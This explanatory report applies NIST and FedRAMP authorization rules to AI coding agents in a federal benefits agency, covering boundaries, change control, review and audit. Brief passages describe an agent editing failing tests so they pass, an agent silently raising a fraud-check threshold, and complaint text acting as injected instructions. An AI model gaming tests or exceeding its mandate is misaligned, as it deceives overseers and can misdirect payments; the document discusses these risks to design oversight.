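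The Defense Department went further in September 2025, when it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its existing risk framework. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes a focus on automation, continuous monitoring and resilience. The department complained that the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual processes, according to Pomerleau's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*. Sivesind's *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (2025) calls the change a move away from periodic checkpoints. According to Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025), contractors may have to supply monitoring data in real time.

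DOD's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches the old Authorize step to the fourth of the new construct's five phases, when a system comes on board for continuous monitoring. Once the system is in operation, dashboards and automated alerts track its risk, but a watch officer decides whether to disconnect it when the risk is high. DOD has more freedom than a civilian agency because many of its systems are national security systems with their own rules. The benefits agency could borrow the dashboards, but it would still have to follow NIST's seven steps.

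Software Fast Track, which the Defense Department launched in spring 2025, comes closer to letting a machine decide. Under the plan, vendors would submit security evidence for their software, including a list of its components and an outside assessment. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of the department's CIO, said that AI tools, rather than people, would review the evidence and that software meeting the requirements would get a provisional authorization.

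An AI review fits NIST's framework if an official then looks at the result and signs the authorization, since software may prepare everything up to that point. Under Circular A-130, a civilian agency could not treat a pass from the AI tool as the authorization itself, because no official would have explicitly accepted the risk of that particular product.

Drafting is less contentious, and companies already sell tools that use language models to write security plans. On June 30, 2026, NIST finalized new guidance on system plans, which emphasizes machine-readable formats so that tools can collect the data automatically. The guidance covers security, privacy and supply chain plans and links their main elements to the framework's steps, according to NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*.

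The rules for the decision itself have not changed. NIST's publication history for SP 800-37 ends with Revision 2, from December 2018. NIST's overview of the framework, updated on July 14, 2026, mentions no newer revision and still defines the Authorize step as a senior official's risk-based decision.

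## Where an AI coding tool sits relative to the authorization boundary

An authorizing official accepts the risk of a particular system, so an agency must decide which system a coding agent belongs to before it can say who accepts the agent's risk. That decision takes some thought because most coding tools have parts that run in different places. A small program runs on the developer's computer, the model runs in a vendor's data center, and the agent's commands may run on other machines that the agency owns.

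### How an agency draws the boundary

The authorization boundary contains the components covered by a single authorization. OMB's Circular A-130 excludes connected systems that are authorized separately. NIST expects the components inside the boundary to generally be under the same direct management, meaning the same budgetary, program or operational authority. Agencies can also group components that support the same mission, handle similar information or run in similar operating environments. A very wide boundary makes risk harder to manage, while drawing many narrow ones raises costs because the agency has to manage more systems separately.

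Agencies have considerable freedom in weighing these factors. The authorizing official is mainly responsible for setting the boundary, with help from the CIO, the system owner and the security and privacy chiefs. The agency revisits the boundary periodically as part of monitoring.

A system often depends on others outside its boundary, such as a login service or a network. NIST calls these enabling systems, and the system they support can inherit controls from them. If the benefits agency's data center controls who can reach the servers, the payment system can inherit that safeguard and refer to it in its security plan. The payment system's official still has to consider the risk of relying on it.

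Three controls in every baseline deal with services and connections:

- SA-9 covers external services. The agency must hold outside providers to its security and privacy requirements, define who oversees them and monitor whether they comply.
- CA-3 covers exchanges of information with other systems. The agency must approve each exchange and document the interface, the safeguards and each side's responsibilities.
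- CA-9 covers connections inside a system, for example between a test server and a code repository. The agency must authorize these and document what passes over them.

CA-3 allows several kinds of agreement, including interconnection security agreements, memoranda of understanding, service-level agreements and user agreements. If one official authorizes both systems, a description in their security plans is enough. CloudApper, which sells a platform for building applications, is too strict when it tells customers that the control requires an interconnection security agreement or a memorandum of understanding.

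The documents differ on whether a vendor's cloud service belongs inside the authorization boundary. The A-130 definition excludes separately authorized systems, but the FedRAMP (2026) rules refer to a federal system that "includes the cloud service offering in its boundary." An agency can probably reconcile the two by putting its use of the service (its accounts, its settings and the data it sends) inside the boundary and leaving the provider's machines to the provider's own assessment. On either reading, a security plan that omits the service is incomplete.

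### Permission to use an outside service

Law and OMB policy require agencies to follow FedRAMP's rules when they use cloud services in their systems, according to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*. After FedRAMP approves a service, which it now calls certification, the agency's authorizing official accepts the risk of the agency's specific use, including the information it processes, the configuration it selects and the integrations it turns on. FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to complete the ATO process for the federal system that uses the cloud service, and FedRAMP warns them not to issue a standalone ATO for the service itself.

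For this situation, NIST's framework provides the authorization to use, in which an official relies on another organization's authorization package for a shared system or cloud service. This is consistent with FedRAMP's warning as long as the official is accepting a defined use. A letter that approved "the coding assistant" for the whole agency, without specifying which systems or data, would be hard to defend.

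After that, the agency has to keep monitoring the service. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* leaves it responsible for its own settings, accounts and logs, and for reviewing the provider's reports of changes. An agency that does not monitor the service has to accept the resulting risk. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, commonly write findings about this monitoring.

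### Four places to put the tool

If a developer installs a coding assistant on an agency laptop and the assistant sends code to a commercial model service without FedRAMP certification, the open file, parts of related files and the developer's question all leave the agency. The laptop's authorization can cover the assistant's program, but no authorization covers the service. The laptop system's authorizing official cannot solve this just by signing an approval, because the agency has to follow FedRAMP's rules. The agency could help the vendor get certified through FedRAMP's agency path or choose a service that is already certified. Until then, the agency would have to assess everything itself. The vendor would give it little evidence, and it would have little control over the vendor.

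Developers may not notice that they are in this position, because a product's commercial and government editions can look much the same. For example, Anthropic says that Claude for Government is authorized at FedRAMP's High level and that Claude Enterprise is not FedRAMP authorized, even when an agency buys it through Amazon's online marketplace.

If the model runs in a FedRAMP-certified cloud, the same text leaves the agency, but it goes to a service that has already been through a security assessment. The certification covers the provider's service, and the ATO of the developers' system covers the agency's use of it. That system's authorizing official must approve the use, and the CIO must approve the purchase. The agency still has to decide which data developers may send and who gets an account, and check whether its settings match the certified configuration.

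GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding tool, has a policy that limits an agency's developers to models on FedRAMP-compliant hosts. According to GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026), the policy is off by default and an administrator must turn it on. An agency that buys Copilot but leaves the policy off could therefore send code to hosts that are not FedRAMP-compliant.

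A coding agent that works only in a development environment adds another concern because it runs commands. If it runs on the agency's machines, its program is a component of the development system, and CA-9 applies to its connections with the code repository and the test database. The model usually still runs in the cloud, and it receives more text because the agent sends it command output and error messages that no developer chose to share. The agent also brings in outside material, such as a software library it downloads from the internet.

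The development system's official has to approve this arrangement, and the agency has to test whether the agent is confined. A tester could log in with the agent's permissions and try to open the live payment database. The tester should also check that the records in the test database are invented and not copied from real recipients. Even if the agent is fully confined, its code can still do damage after someone releases it.

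An agent with credentials for the release pipeline or the live servers is in effect part of the payment system, whichever machine it runs on. The payment system's ATO has to cover the agent, and that system's authorizing official has to accept the risk. The agent's prompts can include live logs and payment records, so information about any of the 400,000 recipients could reach the model service. The agency has to assess what the credentials allow, whether staff can cut the agent off quickly, and what happens to a half-finished release if the model service fails.

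Access to the pipeline deserves the same scrutiny as access to the servers. An agent that can edit the pipeline's instructions may be able to make the pipeline install anything, even if the agent has no password for the live system.

### Authorizing the tool and authorizing the software it writes

CloudApper, which has a product to sell, says the most common misunderstanding is that a coding tool's authorization extends to the applications it produces. The authorization does not cover those applications. Assessors of a coding service examine the provider's infrastructure, access controls and data handling. They do not examine what an agency builds with the service, such as a benefits agency's payment program, which may not have existed at the time of the assessment.

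For example, federal systems that protect information with cryptography must use modules that have passed a government validation program. A coding agent could add a popular encryption library that has never been through that program. The payment system would then be out of compliance, even though the coding service would still be fully certified.

The same reasoning applies to the platform an application runs on. If the benefits agency puts a new program on a certified cloud, the program can inherit safeguards such as locked server rooms and some network protection. But the agency's own code and settings determine which caseworkers may see which recipients' payments, so the program cannot inherit that control, and someone has to assess the code and settings. The program then either joins an existing system as a change to it or gets its own authorization.

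CloudApper makes this point about other companies' tools, but argues that applications on its own platform inherit access controls, logging and validated encryption. This is partly right, because an agency can reuse evidence about a login component that every application must use. But the company also concedes that applications on its platform still belong in the customer's assessment. The platform is "FedRAMP Ready," which FedRAMP treats as a legacy status that a provider can hold while still pursuing certification.

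Code can also be acceptable when the tool used to write it is not authorized. If a developer wrote the rounding fix with an uncertified assistant, the code might pass every test and be suitable for the payment system. The agency would still have a problem, because its developer sent agency information to a service that no official had approved.

CloudApper also warns that a team producing several applications a month with AI will create assessment work faster than most federal compliance programs can handle. That seems likely, and it is a reason for agencies to add small applications to existing systems where they fit and to ask whether some of those applications are worth having.

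### Source code, secrets and controlled information in prompts

Agencies publish some of their source code, but other code may be sensitive. The payment system's code, for example, might include the thresholds that trigger a fraud check, which a dishonest applicant could use to avoid one. Before a developer opens the code with a coding tool attached, the information owner, the official responsible for that information, should decide whether the code may be sent to a model service.

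A service's certification to hold Moderate information does not justify sending it an access key or the password to the payment database, since anyone who obtained the stored prompt could use them. Developers rarely paste passwords or keys into a prompt on purpose. More often, an agent picks them up from a configuration file while looking for the cause of a bug. The agency should keep such files out of the agent's reach and replace any password or key that gets into a prompt.

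Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Many personal records qualify. Federal regulations require at least Moderate protection for the confidentiality of CUI in federal systems, so a coding service certified only at the Low level is poorly suited to handling it. Real records can get into a prompt by accident. If a test fails and the error message includes a recipient's name and Social Security number, the agent may send the whole message to the model.

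Anthropic cites an outside attestation, based on NIST Special Publication 800-171, that Claude Enterprise meets the requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI). NIST wrote that publication for nonfederal systems, such as a contractor's own network, so the attestation may help a contractor. It does not replace the FedRAMP certification that an agency needs for a cloud service.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says OpenAI will not train models on customer data. This prevents one kind of leak, but the agency also needs to know how long its prompts will stay on the provider's machines under the service's retention policy.

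### The boundary in the benefits example

The benefits agency could reasonably draw two boundaries. The boundary around the payment system would contain the servers that calculate payments, the database of payment records, the staff who run them and the release pipeline. The pipeline would be inside because it can replace the program on the live servers.

The development system's boundary would contain the developers' laptops, the code repository, the test servers and the isolated environment where the agent runs its commands. The model service would be a certified cloud service, and the development system's security plan would describe how the agency uses it. Both systems would rely on the agency's login service as an enabling system.

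The development system would send prompts and command output to the model service under SA-9. It would send finished code to the payment system's pipeline under CA-3, once a named developer had approved it. No payment records would go back to the development system, and the agent would have no account in the payment system. These limits would not prevent the rounding fix, since three invented amounts are enough to reproduce the bug.

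The agency might rate the development system Low for confidentiality because it holds no payment records. Its integrity rating should probably match the payment system's Moderate rating, since anyone who tampers with code in development could change what people are paid.

If the two systems have separate boundaries and different authorizing officials, the payment system's official might know only that code arrives from elsewhere, and never learn that an agent writes it. Putting the developers inside the payment system's boundary would solve that, but it makes little sense if they also work on nine other systems. It would be simpler for the payment system's plan to state how its code is produced and for its official to set terms for accepting it. NIST makes the official accountable for the use of components and services from external providers, so the official has good reason to apply the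 same scrutiny to code from elsewhere in the agency.

### When a change to the tool is significant

Each agency sets its own criteria for whether a change to a coding tool is significant. In practice, the system owner's staff would analyze a proposed change, and the authorizing official would decide whether it requires a new authorization. The vendor may call an update minor, but it has no say in the decision.

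Changes in permissions are the easiest to judge. If the benefits agency gave its agent permission to release code as well as write it, the agent would move from the development system into the payment system. That would almost certainly be a significant change for the payment system, because its authorizing official accepted the risk on the understanding that a person would release the code.

The review a new connection needs depends on what passes over it. Letting the agent read a list of test results on the same server may need only a CA-9 entry. Connecting it to the complaints inbox is more serious, because recipients' personal details would flow to the model and strangers could write text that the agent then treats as instructions. Live web search is also more serious, because a search query can carry information out of the agency. For the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT on the web, OpenAI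 supports only searches of stored copies of web pages.

A provider can generally update a certified service without asking each agency first, so an agency may be able to judge a new model version only after it arrives. A routine update is unlikely to be a significant change if a developer reads every suggestion. If the agent releases code with nobody watching, the agency should repeat its tests on the new model and let the authorizing official decide what the results mean.

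Staying on an old model is a partial solution. OpenAI offers fixed snapshots of models in its FedRAMP service but does not offer legacy models, so a snapshot may not stay available for long. On Copilot, an agency's developers may use different models. GitHub listed 11 models for its FedRAMP policy in September 2026, so an agency that tested only one should restrict developers to it or test the others.

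A change can also take a tool outside the setup that the vendor supports for FedRAMP. OpenAI requires agencies that use its coding agent, Codex, to install an exact version with a special configuration file and to leave that file unmodified. A developer who edits the file to add a connection breaks those conditions, even if the agency would not consider the change significant. The agency should lock the file because such an edit could take only a minute.

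### Which coding tools have authorization in late 2026

FedRAMP publishes certifications in its online Marketplace, which it calls the authoritative place to confirm a service's status. The Marketplace also lists services still working toward certification, so a listing alone does not show that a service is certified. The security company Casco appeared there in August 2026, and *Casco is the first standalone FedRAMP-listed agentic offensive security platform* (Brandel, 2026) calls the listing a first step toward certification.

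FedRAMP now sorts certifications into classes. According to FedRAMP, Class A is for pilots, and Classes B, C and D correspond to Low, Moderate and High. Certifications also come in two types, the older Rev5 and the faster 20x. Some of the best-known AI services entered FedRAMP through a 20x pilot. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company with a full 20x certification at Class C.

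| Tool | Authorization status | What it covers for coding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | FedRAMP lists OpenAI's service as certified since January 9, 2026, at Class C, through the 20x pilot | In October, OpenAI supported the command-line version with an API key; the desktop app was in limited rollout |
| GitHub Copilot | On November 22, FedRAMP showed GitHub Enterprise Cloud with Data Residency among recent Marketplace additions, without its status | GitHub includes all generally available features, among them its agents, and states that the model hosts and infrastructure meet the Moderate standard |
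| Claude Code | No certification of its own; Anthropic describes the Amazon and Google government clouds that host its models as FedRAMP High | Agencies can run it through those clouds; in July, Claude for Government did not yet include it |
| Gemini for Government | Class B, through the 20x pilot, according to Will | An agency would need to check which coding features the certification includes |
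| Cursor, Replit for Government, Factory for Government | Among recent Marketplace additions on November 22, according to FedRAMP, without their status | An agency would need to confirm certification before use |

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a model is only a software component, as Anthropic explains. GitHub uses the terms more loosely when it describes its Copilot policy as restricting developers to models with FedRAMP Moderate certification. Its list includes Anthropic's models, and the distinction matters because the same Claude model can be available from both a certified host and an uncertified one.

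A certification may also leave out the feature an agency wants, so checking the product's name is not enough. In November 2026, FedRAMP (2026) began showing a description and availability date for each certified service on a product's Marketplace page. That month, it also added a tab that lists the outside resources each product depends on and separates the certified ones from the rest. An authorizing official should check that tab before approving a coding tool that runs on other companies' models.

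## Approving, testing and reviewing code changes

The benefits agency's coding agent works in a separate development system, so it can write the rounding fix without touching live payments. Before the fix can change anyone's payment, the agency must take it through seven controls on software changes. These controls require the agency to approve, analyze, test and record its changes, but they rarely specify that a human must do so. Dual authorization, which means approval by two people, and manual code review by definition require people, but none of NIST's baselines includes either safeguard.

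### How the controls refer to people

Each control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) has a requirement followed by an explanatory discussion. Most requirements start with a verb, as in "Analyze changes to the system", and the implied subject is the agency, which can act through staff, contractors or software. The discussions contain most of the references to people, although the requirement in CA-6, the control on authorization, refers to a senior official. An agency that departs from a discussion has not necessarily broken the requirement, but it should expect questions from an assessor who uses the discussion to interpret that requirement.

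Many requirements also contain blanks, called parameters, that the agency fills in. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Services Acquisition (SA) Standard* (2025), for example, combines NIST's controls with the department's own parameter values. An agency that wants a human developer to approve every release can often write that into a parameter.

NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, still updated) lists 5.2.0, from August 2025, as the latest release of the catalogue. That release did not change the baselines. Of the seven controls here, only SA-15 gained an enhancement, which concerns the format of software logs.

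| Control | What the agency must decide or do | People in the requirement | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which types of change need formal control, approve or reject those changes, keep records, and oversee the process through a body that convenes | None; the agency defines the body | Moderate, High |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Work out a change's possible effects on security and privacy before making it | None; the discussion expects qualified staff | Low, Moderate, High, Privacy |
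| CM-5, access for change | Decide who or what may make changes, and enforce that | None; the discussion mentions "qualified and authorized individuals" | Low, Moderate, High |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Decide which duties different individuals must hold, and set system access to match | "Individuals" | Moderate, High |
| SA-10, developer configuration management | Make the developer control changes, implement only approved ones and track security flaws | The developer, and whoever the agency picks to receive flaw reports | Moderate, High |
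| SA-11, developer testing | Make the developer plan and run tests, keep the evidence and correct flaws | The developer | Moderate, High, Privacy |
| SA-15, development process | Make the developer follow a documented process and record its tools and their settings; review these periodically | The developer | Moderate, High |

NIST sets the baselines in a companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. Of these controls, only CM-4 and CM-5 apply to low-impact systems. An agency could let an AI agent change a low-impact system for booking meeting rooms without an approval step, as long as the agency analyzed each change first and restricted who and what could make changes. If the system held personal data, the privacy baseline, which applies at every impact level, would add SA-11.

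AC-5 comes closest to requiring a second person, but the agency chooses which duties to separate. NIST's discussion gives the example of not letting staff who administer access controls also administer audits, and does not mention writing and approving code. An agency that leaves those two duties off its list can comply with AC-5 while one person does both, though an assessor might well question the omission.

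The three SA controls assign duties to "the developer", which can be a contractor or an in-house team. A coding agent is not a developer in this sense, since the agency cannot hold it to a contract or to staff rules. It fits better under SA-15 as a development tool, although NIST's examples of such tools are programming languages and computer-aided design systems. The benefits agency's development team would then have to document the agent it uses, the agent's model and permissions, and the instruction files that tell the agent how to work. If someone edited those files to let the agent skip tests on small changes, the team would have to record and manage the edit as a change to the development process.

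Few teams seem to manage these files that carefully. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 58% had only one commit, meaning that nobody had revised them since adding them. Under 1% declared any limits on what the agent could do, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. Madatha treats both findings as indicative only, and the second rests on 31 confirmed cases. Public repositories are also a weak guide to federal ones. Still, a federal team with the same habits would struggle to show an assessor the documented settings that SA-15 requires.

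### Enhancements that presuppose people

AC-3(2) requires dual authorization for the privileged commands or other actions that the agency lists, and CM-5(4) requires it for changes to components that the agency selects. Neither requirement defines the term, but NIST's discussions explain that it means approval by two individuals. For CM-5(4), both must be qualified to judge whether the change correctly implements what the agency approved, and they are accountable for the change. An AI reviewer might have the skill to make that judgment, but it cannot be accountable because the agency has no way to discipline it.

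Neither enhancement is in the Low, Moderate or High baseline. Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the catalogue, lists no baseline for CM-5(4), and FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* does not select it for cloud services in any class. For stricter settings, a separate NIST publication calls for dual authorization of critical or sensitive operations that affect controlled unclassified information, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*.

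CM-3(4) is in the Moderate and High baselines, according to CSF Tools' *CM-3*. It requires the agency to put security and privacy representatives on the body that oversees changes, often called a change control board. NIST's examples of these representatives are all people, such as a system security officer or the senior agency official for privacy. NIST wants their expertise because a change can have side effects that its author did not foresee.

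So the benefits agency needs human members on its board, unless it justifies tailoring the enhancement out. But the board does not have to vote on every change. Under CM-3, the agency decides how often the board meets or what conditions trigger a meeting. A board that meets monthly cannot individually approve 200 changes a week, so it would probably set the rules for approval and review the exceptions.

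SA-11(4) requires the developer to review specified code manually. According to CSF Tools' *SA-11*, no baseline includes this or any other SA-11 enhancement. FedRAMP adds some of the enhancements for cloud services. According to its *System and Services Acquisition*, Classes C and D include static code analysis, in which a tool scans code for known kinds of flaws without running it, but not manual review.

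NIST usually reserves manual code review, SA-11(4), for critical components. Manual review finds weaknesses that can be recognized only by someone who knows what the application is for, which according to NIST automated tools mostly don't. That was a fair description of code scanners in 2020. A current AI model can read a benefits statute, a complaint and the code together, so an agency might argue that an AI review now serves the same purpose. The agency may be right, but an AI review is still not manual, so an agency that had selected SA-11(4) would have to change its security plan openly before relying on one instead.

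Agencies can apply the enhancement broadly or narrowly. SPARTA, a space-security reference from the Aerospace Corporation, includes a sample requirement for manual review of all flight code. The benefits agency could choose a narrower scope. SA-15(3), which the Moderate and High baselines include, requires the developer to analyze which parts of a system are most critical. The payment calculation would surely rank high, so the agency could require a person to read every change to it and let tools check lower-ranked parts, such as the layout of a monthly report.

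### Enhancements that call for automation

CM-3(1), in the High baseline, requires software to document proposed changes, request a decision from the approval authorities, flag overdue requests and block changes until the designated approvals arrive. CM-5(1), also in the High baseline, requires software to enforce access restrictions and log their enforcement. Under both controls, the software enforces decisions the agency has already made.

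Optional enhancements automate more of the process. Under CM-3(3), software installs approved changes across the agency's machines. Under CM-3(5), it responds to unauthorized changes, for instance by halting part of the system. Other enhancements cover automated testing. SA-15(7) covers automated vulnerability analysis, and NIST comments that tools can be more effective than other methods on large and complex systems. In separate guidance on verifying software, NIST (2021) recommends automated testing partly "to minimize human effort".

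NIST evidently does not object to software that tests, installs or stops code, but none of the enhancements to CM-3 automates the approval itself. An agency could in principle designate a program as the approval authority under CM-3(1), since NIST leaves that parameter open, but that would be an odd use of an enhancement meant to ensure that approvers see and answer requests.

### The rounding fix from complaint to release

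Suppose a recipient complains about a missing cent and the complaint becomes a ticket. The agent proposes a fix, writes tests and opens a merge request, which is a proposal to add edits to the main copy of the code. The payment system is rated Moderate. The table shows what a person must do at each step and the evidence an assessor would probably ask for.

| Step | A person's part | Likely evidence |
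|---|---|---|
| Decide which rounding rule applies | Must act, under benefits law and not under these controls | The program office's written answer, attached to the ticket |
| Write the fix | Need not act | Documented agent version and settings; repository history |
| Write and run tests | Need not act | Test plan, the tests themselves and their results |
| Open the merge request | Need not act | A merge request linked to the ticket |
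| Analyze the impact | Must act if the agency follows NIST's discussion; software may draft | The written analysis, tool outputs and the analyst's qualifications |
| Read the code | May act; must if the agency has selected SA-11(4) or its own policy says so | Review comments and the reviewer's identity |
| Approve the change | Must act, at least by setting and overseeing the approval rules | The decision record, the board's membership and its minutes |
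| Install the change | Need not act | Pipeline log; list of accounts that can release code |
| Check the system afterward | Need not act | Results showing that affected safeguards still work |

Several of these steps require less human involvement than many developers would expect, but the impact analysis is harder to delegate to an AI agent. NIST's discussion of CM-4 states that personnel with security or privacy responsibilities conduct the analysis and have the skills to do it. An agent could draft it well, since it has just read all the relevant code. For the payment system, a security officer would still need to check the draft and accept it as the agency's analysis. According to grokify's *CM*, which reproduces the assessment procedures, an assessor can examine the analysis, the outputs of analysis tools, change control records, audit records and documents on the separation of test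 and live environments.

CM-4 is also limited to security and privacy impacts, and this fix may have none. It would still change many payments, and some recipients would lose money. For a recipient whose three parts come to $210.336, $95.336 and $40.336, the old program pays $346.02, while the fixed program would pay $346.01. No payment would change by more than a cent, so the total effect across 400,000 recipients is at most $4,000 a month. An analyst could correctly report no security or privacy impact and never mention the changed payments, so the agency should also have someone from the benefits program review the fix.

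Leaving small code fixes off its list of controlled changes would do little to help the agency avoid a human decision on each one. SA-10 would still require the developer to implement only changes that the agency has approved, and CM-4 covers changes of every size.

A standing approval is more promising. The board could approve a category of changes in advance, such as wording updates to help pages, and let the pipeline release any change that fits. NIST does not prescribe the form of the decision, so this is a reasonable reading of CM-3 when one impact analysis can cover everything in the category. A standing approval is poorly suited to payment calculations, because two edits of the same length can have very different effects. Even where CM-3 permits a standing approval, the authorizing official may have required a named developer to approve each release as a condition of the ATO.

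*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), written by an employee of the technology company DoiT International, sorts coding tasks into three categories based on their regulatory impact, their closeness to customers, how easily the organization can reverse them and how sensitive the data is. For the riskiest tasks, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and then authorizes the release. For the middle group, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. For the rest, changes are released automatically and monitored. A task can move to lighter oversight only after at least 20 consecutive clean releases, among other conditions.

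Kang designed the scheme mainly for banks and estimates that it would preserve 84% to 97% of an agent's speed, but the estimate comes from a model, not from use in a working organization. Its early approval step is still worth borrowing. Changing the payment calculation resembles Kang's example of changing a credit-approval threshold, which belongs in the riskiest group. An official would therefore settle the rounding rule before the agent writes anything, when a wrong assumption is still easy to correct.

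### One developer directs the agent and approves its code

Suppose one developer tells the agent to fix the rounding, reads the result and approves the merge request. CM-3 alone does not forbid this. But if the agency requires dual authorization for the payment code, this violates the requirement because only one person has approved the change.

Whether a developer's approval of code written by an agent they started complies with AC-5 depends on which duties the agency has listed for separation. If the list separates writing payment code from approving it, the developer has probably done both, because NIST's access controls cover users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes the agent. Access permissions that let the developer approve the agent's work would then fail to support that separation. If the agency never listed those duties, the arrangement complies with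 the wording of AC-5 but defeats its purpose.

NIST describes that purpose as reducing abuse of privileges and the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". A dishonest developer could tell the agent to add $20 a month to a relative's payments, then describe the change as a rounding exception and approve it. If another developer had to approve the change, the dishonest one would have to deceive or recruit them. The agent might refuse the instruction, but the agency should not count on that, since the developer can disguise the request or write the code by hand.

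Agencies can also create this problem by accident. Many teams set their repository to stop authors from approving their own merge requests. If the agent has its own account, the repository treats the agent as the author and the developer who directed it as an independent approver. To prevent this, the agency would have to record who directed the agent and bar that person from approving the result.

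A developer reviewing an AI agent's code is better placed to catch honest mistakes than a programmer rereading their own work, because the developer didn't write the code. However, developers may not read such code carefully. One attentive developer may be enough for a low-risk internal tool, but a second reviewer seems worth the delay for a program that sends money to 400,000 people.

### One AI tool reviews another's code

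AI review is acceptable as a form of testing. Under SA-11, the agency sets the depth and coverage of testing, and NIST lists automated analysis alongside manual review as a possible approach. A second AI tool can read the merge request and report problems, giving the human approver more evidence.

CM-3 does not specify who must approve a change, so the agency could designate the AI reviewing tool as the only approver for some category of changes, with the human members of the board overseeing the arrangement. I expect assessors to disagree about this. CM-3 requires "explicit consideration" of the impact analyses, and one assessor might accept the tool's written reasoning while another might want evidence that a person considered the analyses. The AI review still cannot count as manual review under SA-11(4) or as one of the two approvals under dual authorization. It also does not separate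 the duties of two individuals if one developer controls both the coding tool and the reviewing tool.

Madatha objects in principle that one non-deterministic component cannot be a trustworthy control on another. A non-deterministic program can give different answers to the same input, as language models often do. The objection seems right for access restrictions. Whether the agent can reach the live servers should depend on ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, not on a model's judgment. Applied to code review, however, the argument would also rule out human reviewers, who are inconsistent too and whom organizations have relied on for decades. It matters more whether the reviewer tends to miss the same errors that the author makes.

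NIST defines independence between programs in AC-4(27), which calls for redundant, independent filters to inspect information passing between security domains. It defines these as filters that have different code bases and supporting libraries and run as separate processes, such as two image filters built on different vendors' libraries. By analogy, the benefits agency could use a reviewing model from a different vendor, run it separately and withhold from it the first agent's explanation of its work. The two models might still miss the same errors, particularly if both are given the same ambiguous ticket.

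Read literally, Kang's rule that an agent cannot approve its own release would allow a second agent to approve it. But Kang still requires a person to approve releases in the two riskier groups, which is sensible. For low-risk changes, the agency can include AI approval in its process and defend that choice. If only an AI approved a change to the payment calculation, that might satisfy a narrow reading of CM-3, but no person would have decided on the change.

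### The agent writes the code and its tests

An AI agent that writes both the fix and the tests does not violate SA-11. The control requires the developer to test and to keep evidence, and programmers have long written tests for their own code. SA-11(3) calls for an "independent agent" to verify the developer's test plans and evidence, but no baseline includes it. NIST plainly meant a person or an organization, not an AI, because its discussion refers to the agent's training, certifications and experience.

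When an AI agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can cause an error and keep the tests from catching it. If the agent picks the wrong rounding rule, for example, more tests from that agent would not help, because they would rest on the same assumption.

The agency can fix this by getting the expected answers from someone else. A benefits specialist who cannot program could still work out a dozen payments by hand, including some for which the two rounding methods give different results, and the agent could turn those into tests. This would take perhaps an hour and would test the interpretation of the law as well as the arithmetic.

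Agents can also make a failing test pass by editing the test. NIST's discussion of SA-10 lists "test fixtures and documentation", along with source code, among the items developers keep under configuration management. If the agency designates tests for configuration management, edits to them also need approval. It would be sensible for the pipeline to flag any merge request in which the agent alters an existing test and send it to a person for review.

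### Emergency patches

Suppose the agency learns at 2 a.m. that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the payment system's login page. The agent writes a patch in ten minutes, but the board's members are asleep. CM-3 has no exception for emergencies, and NIST's discussion expressly includes unscheduled changes and vulnerability fixes in change control. The agency can plan for emergencies, though, because CM-3 lets it define the conditions that convene the board. It could authorize one on-call official to decide at night and report to the full board in the morning.

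CM-4 is less flexible because it requires the analysis "prior to change implementation", so an agency that patches first and analyzes later violates it. But CM-4 sets no minimum length, so a security officer could read a one-page analysis that the agent drafted, check the main points and accept it before the release. CM-3(2), in the Moderate and High baselines, requires testing before the agency finalizes the change. "Finalizing" arguably allows a temporary installation on a few servers while tests continue, but an agency that relies on this reading should write it into its procedures in advance.

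MeriTalk's report on the 2025 update to the catalogue quotes NIST's warning that a quick patch reduces attackers' opportunity but that "the less thoroughly tested patch" could disrupt operations. AI tools ease this trade-off a little because they can draft the analysis and run hundreds of tests while the on-call official is logging in, so there is less reason to skip the analysis or the tests.

An agency that has adopted dual authorization needs a plan for emergencies when only one approver is available. Under the earlier wording of AC-3(2), reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organizations did not require two approvals when immediate action was necessary for public or environmental safety. In the current discussion, NIST only tells them to consider the risk of using dual authorization in such situations. An agency can add AC-3(10), which lets designated roles override access controls under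 conditions the agency defines, with a record of each override. NIST's examples are threats to human life and to critical missions, and a compromised payment system could qualify as a threat to a critical mission.

None of this requires the agency to let the agent release its own patch. Under CM-3(5), software can automatically halt part of the system when someone changes it without authorization, and an agency could set up a similar response to an attack. The pipeline could automatically take the login page offline and leave the patch for a person to approve. Recipients would be unable to log in for an hour, but at 2 a.m. that would probably do less harm than a bad patch to a system that pays 400,000 people.

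## Identities, permissions and audit records for coding agents

Requiring a second developer to approve a change does little good if the records do not show who made it. Suppose Elena Ortiz, a developer at a benefits agency, asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error, and the change it submits also raises the dollar amount that triggers a fraud check. The reviewer misses this, and nobody notices for a month. An investigator then has to find out whether Ortiz asked for the new threshold or the agent changed it on its own. Whether the investigator can tell depends largely on which account the agent used and what the agency logged.

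### Processes that act for a person

SP 800-53 defines a system user as an individual or a "process acting on behalf of an individual" that is authorized to access the system. The agent that Ortiz started is such a process, so the agency's access rules apply to it as well as to people. The same has long been true of a script that a programmer schedules to run overnight.

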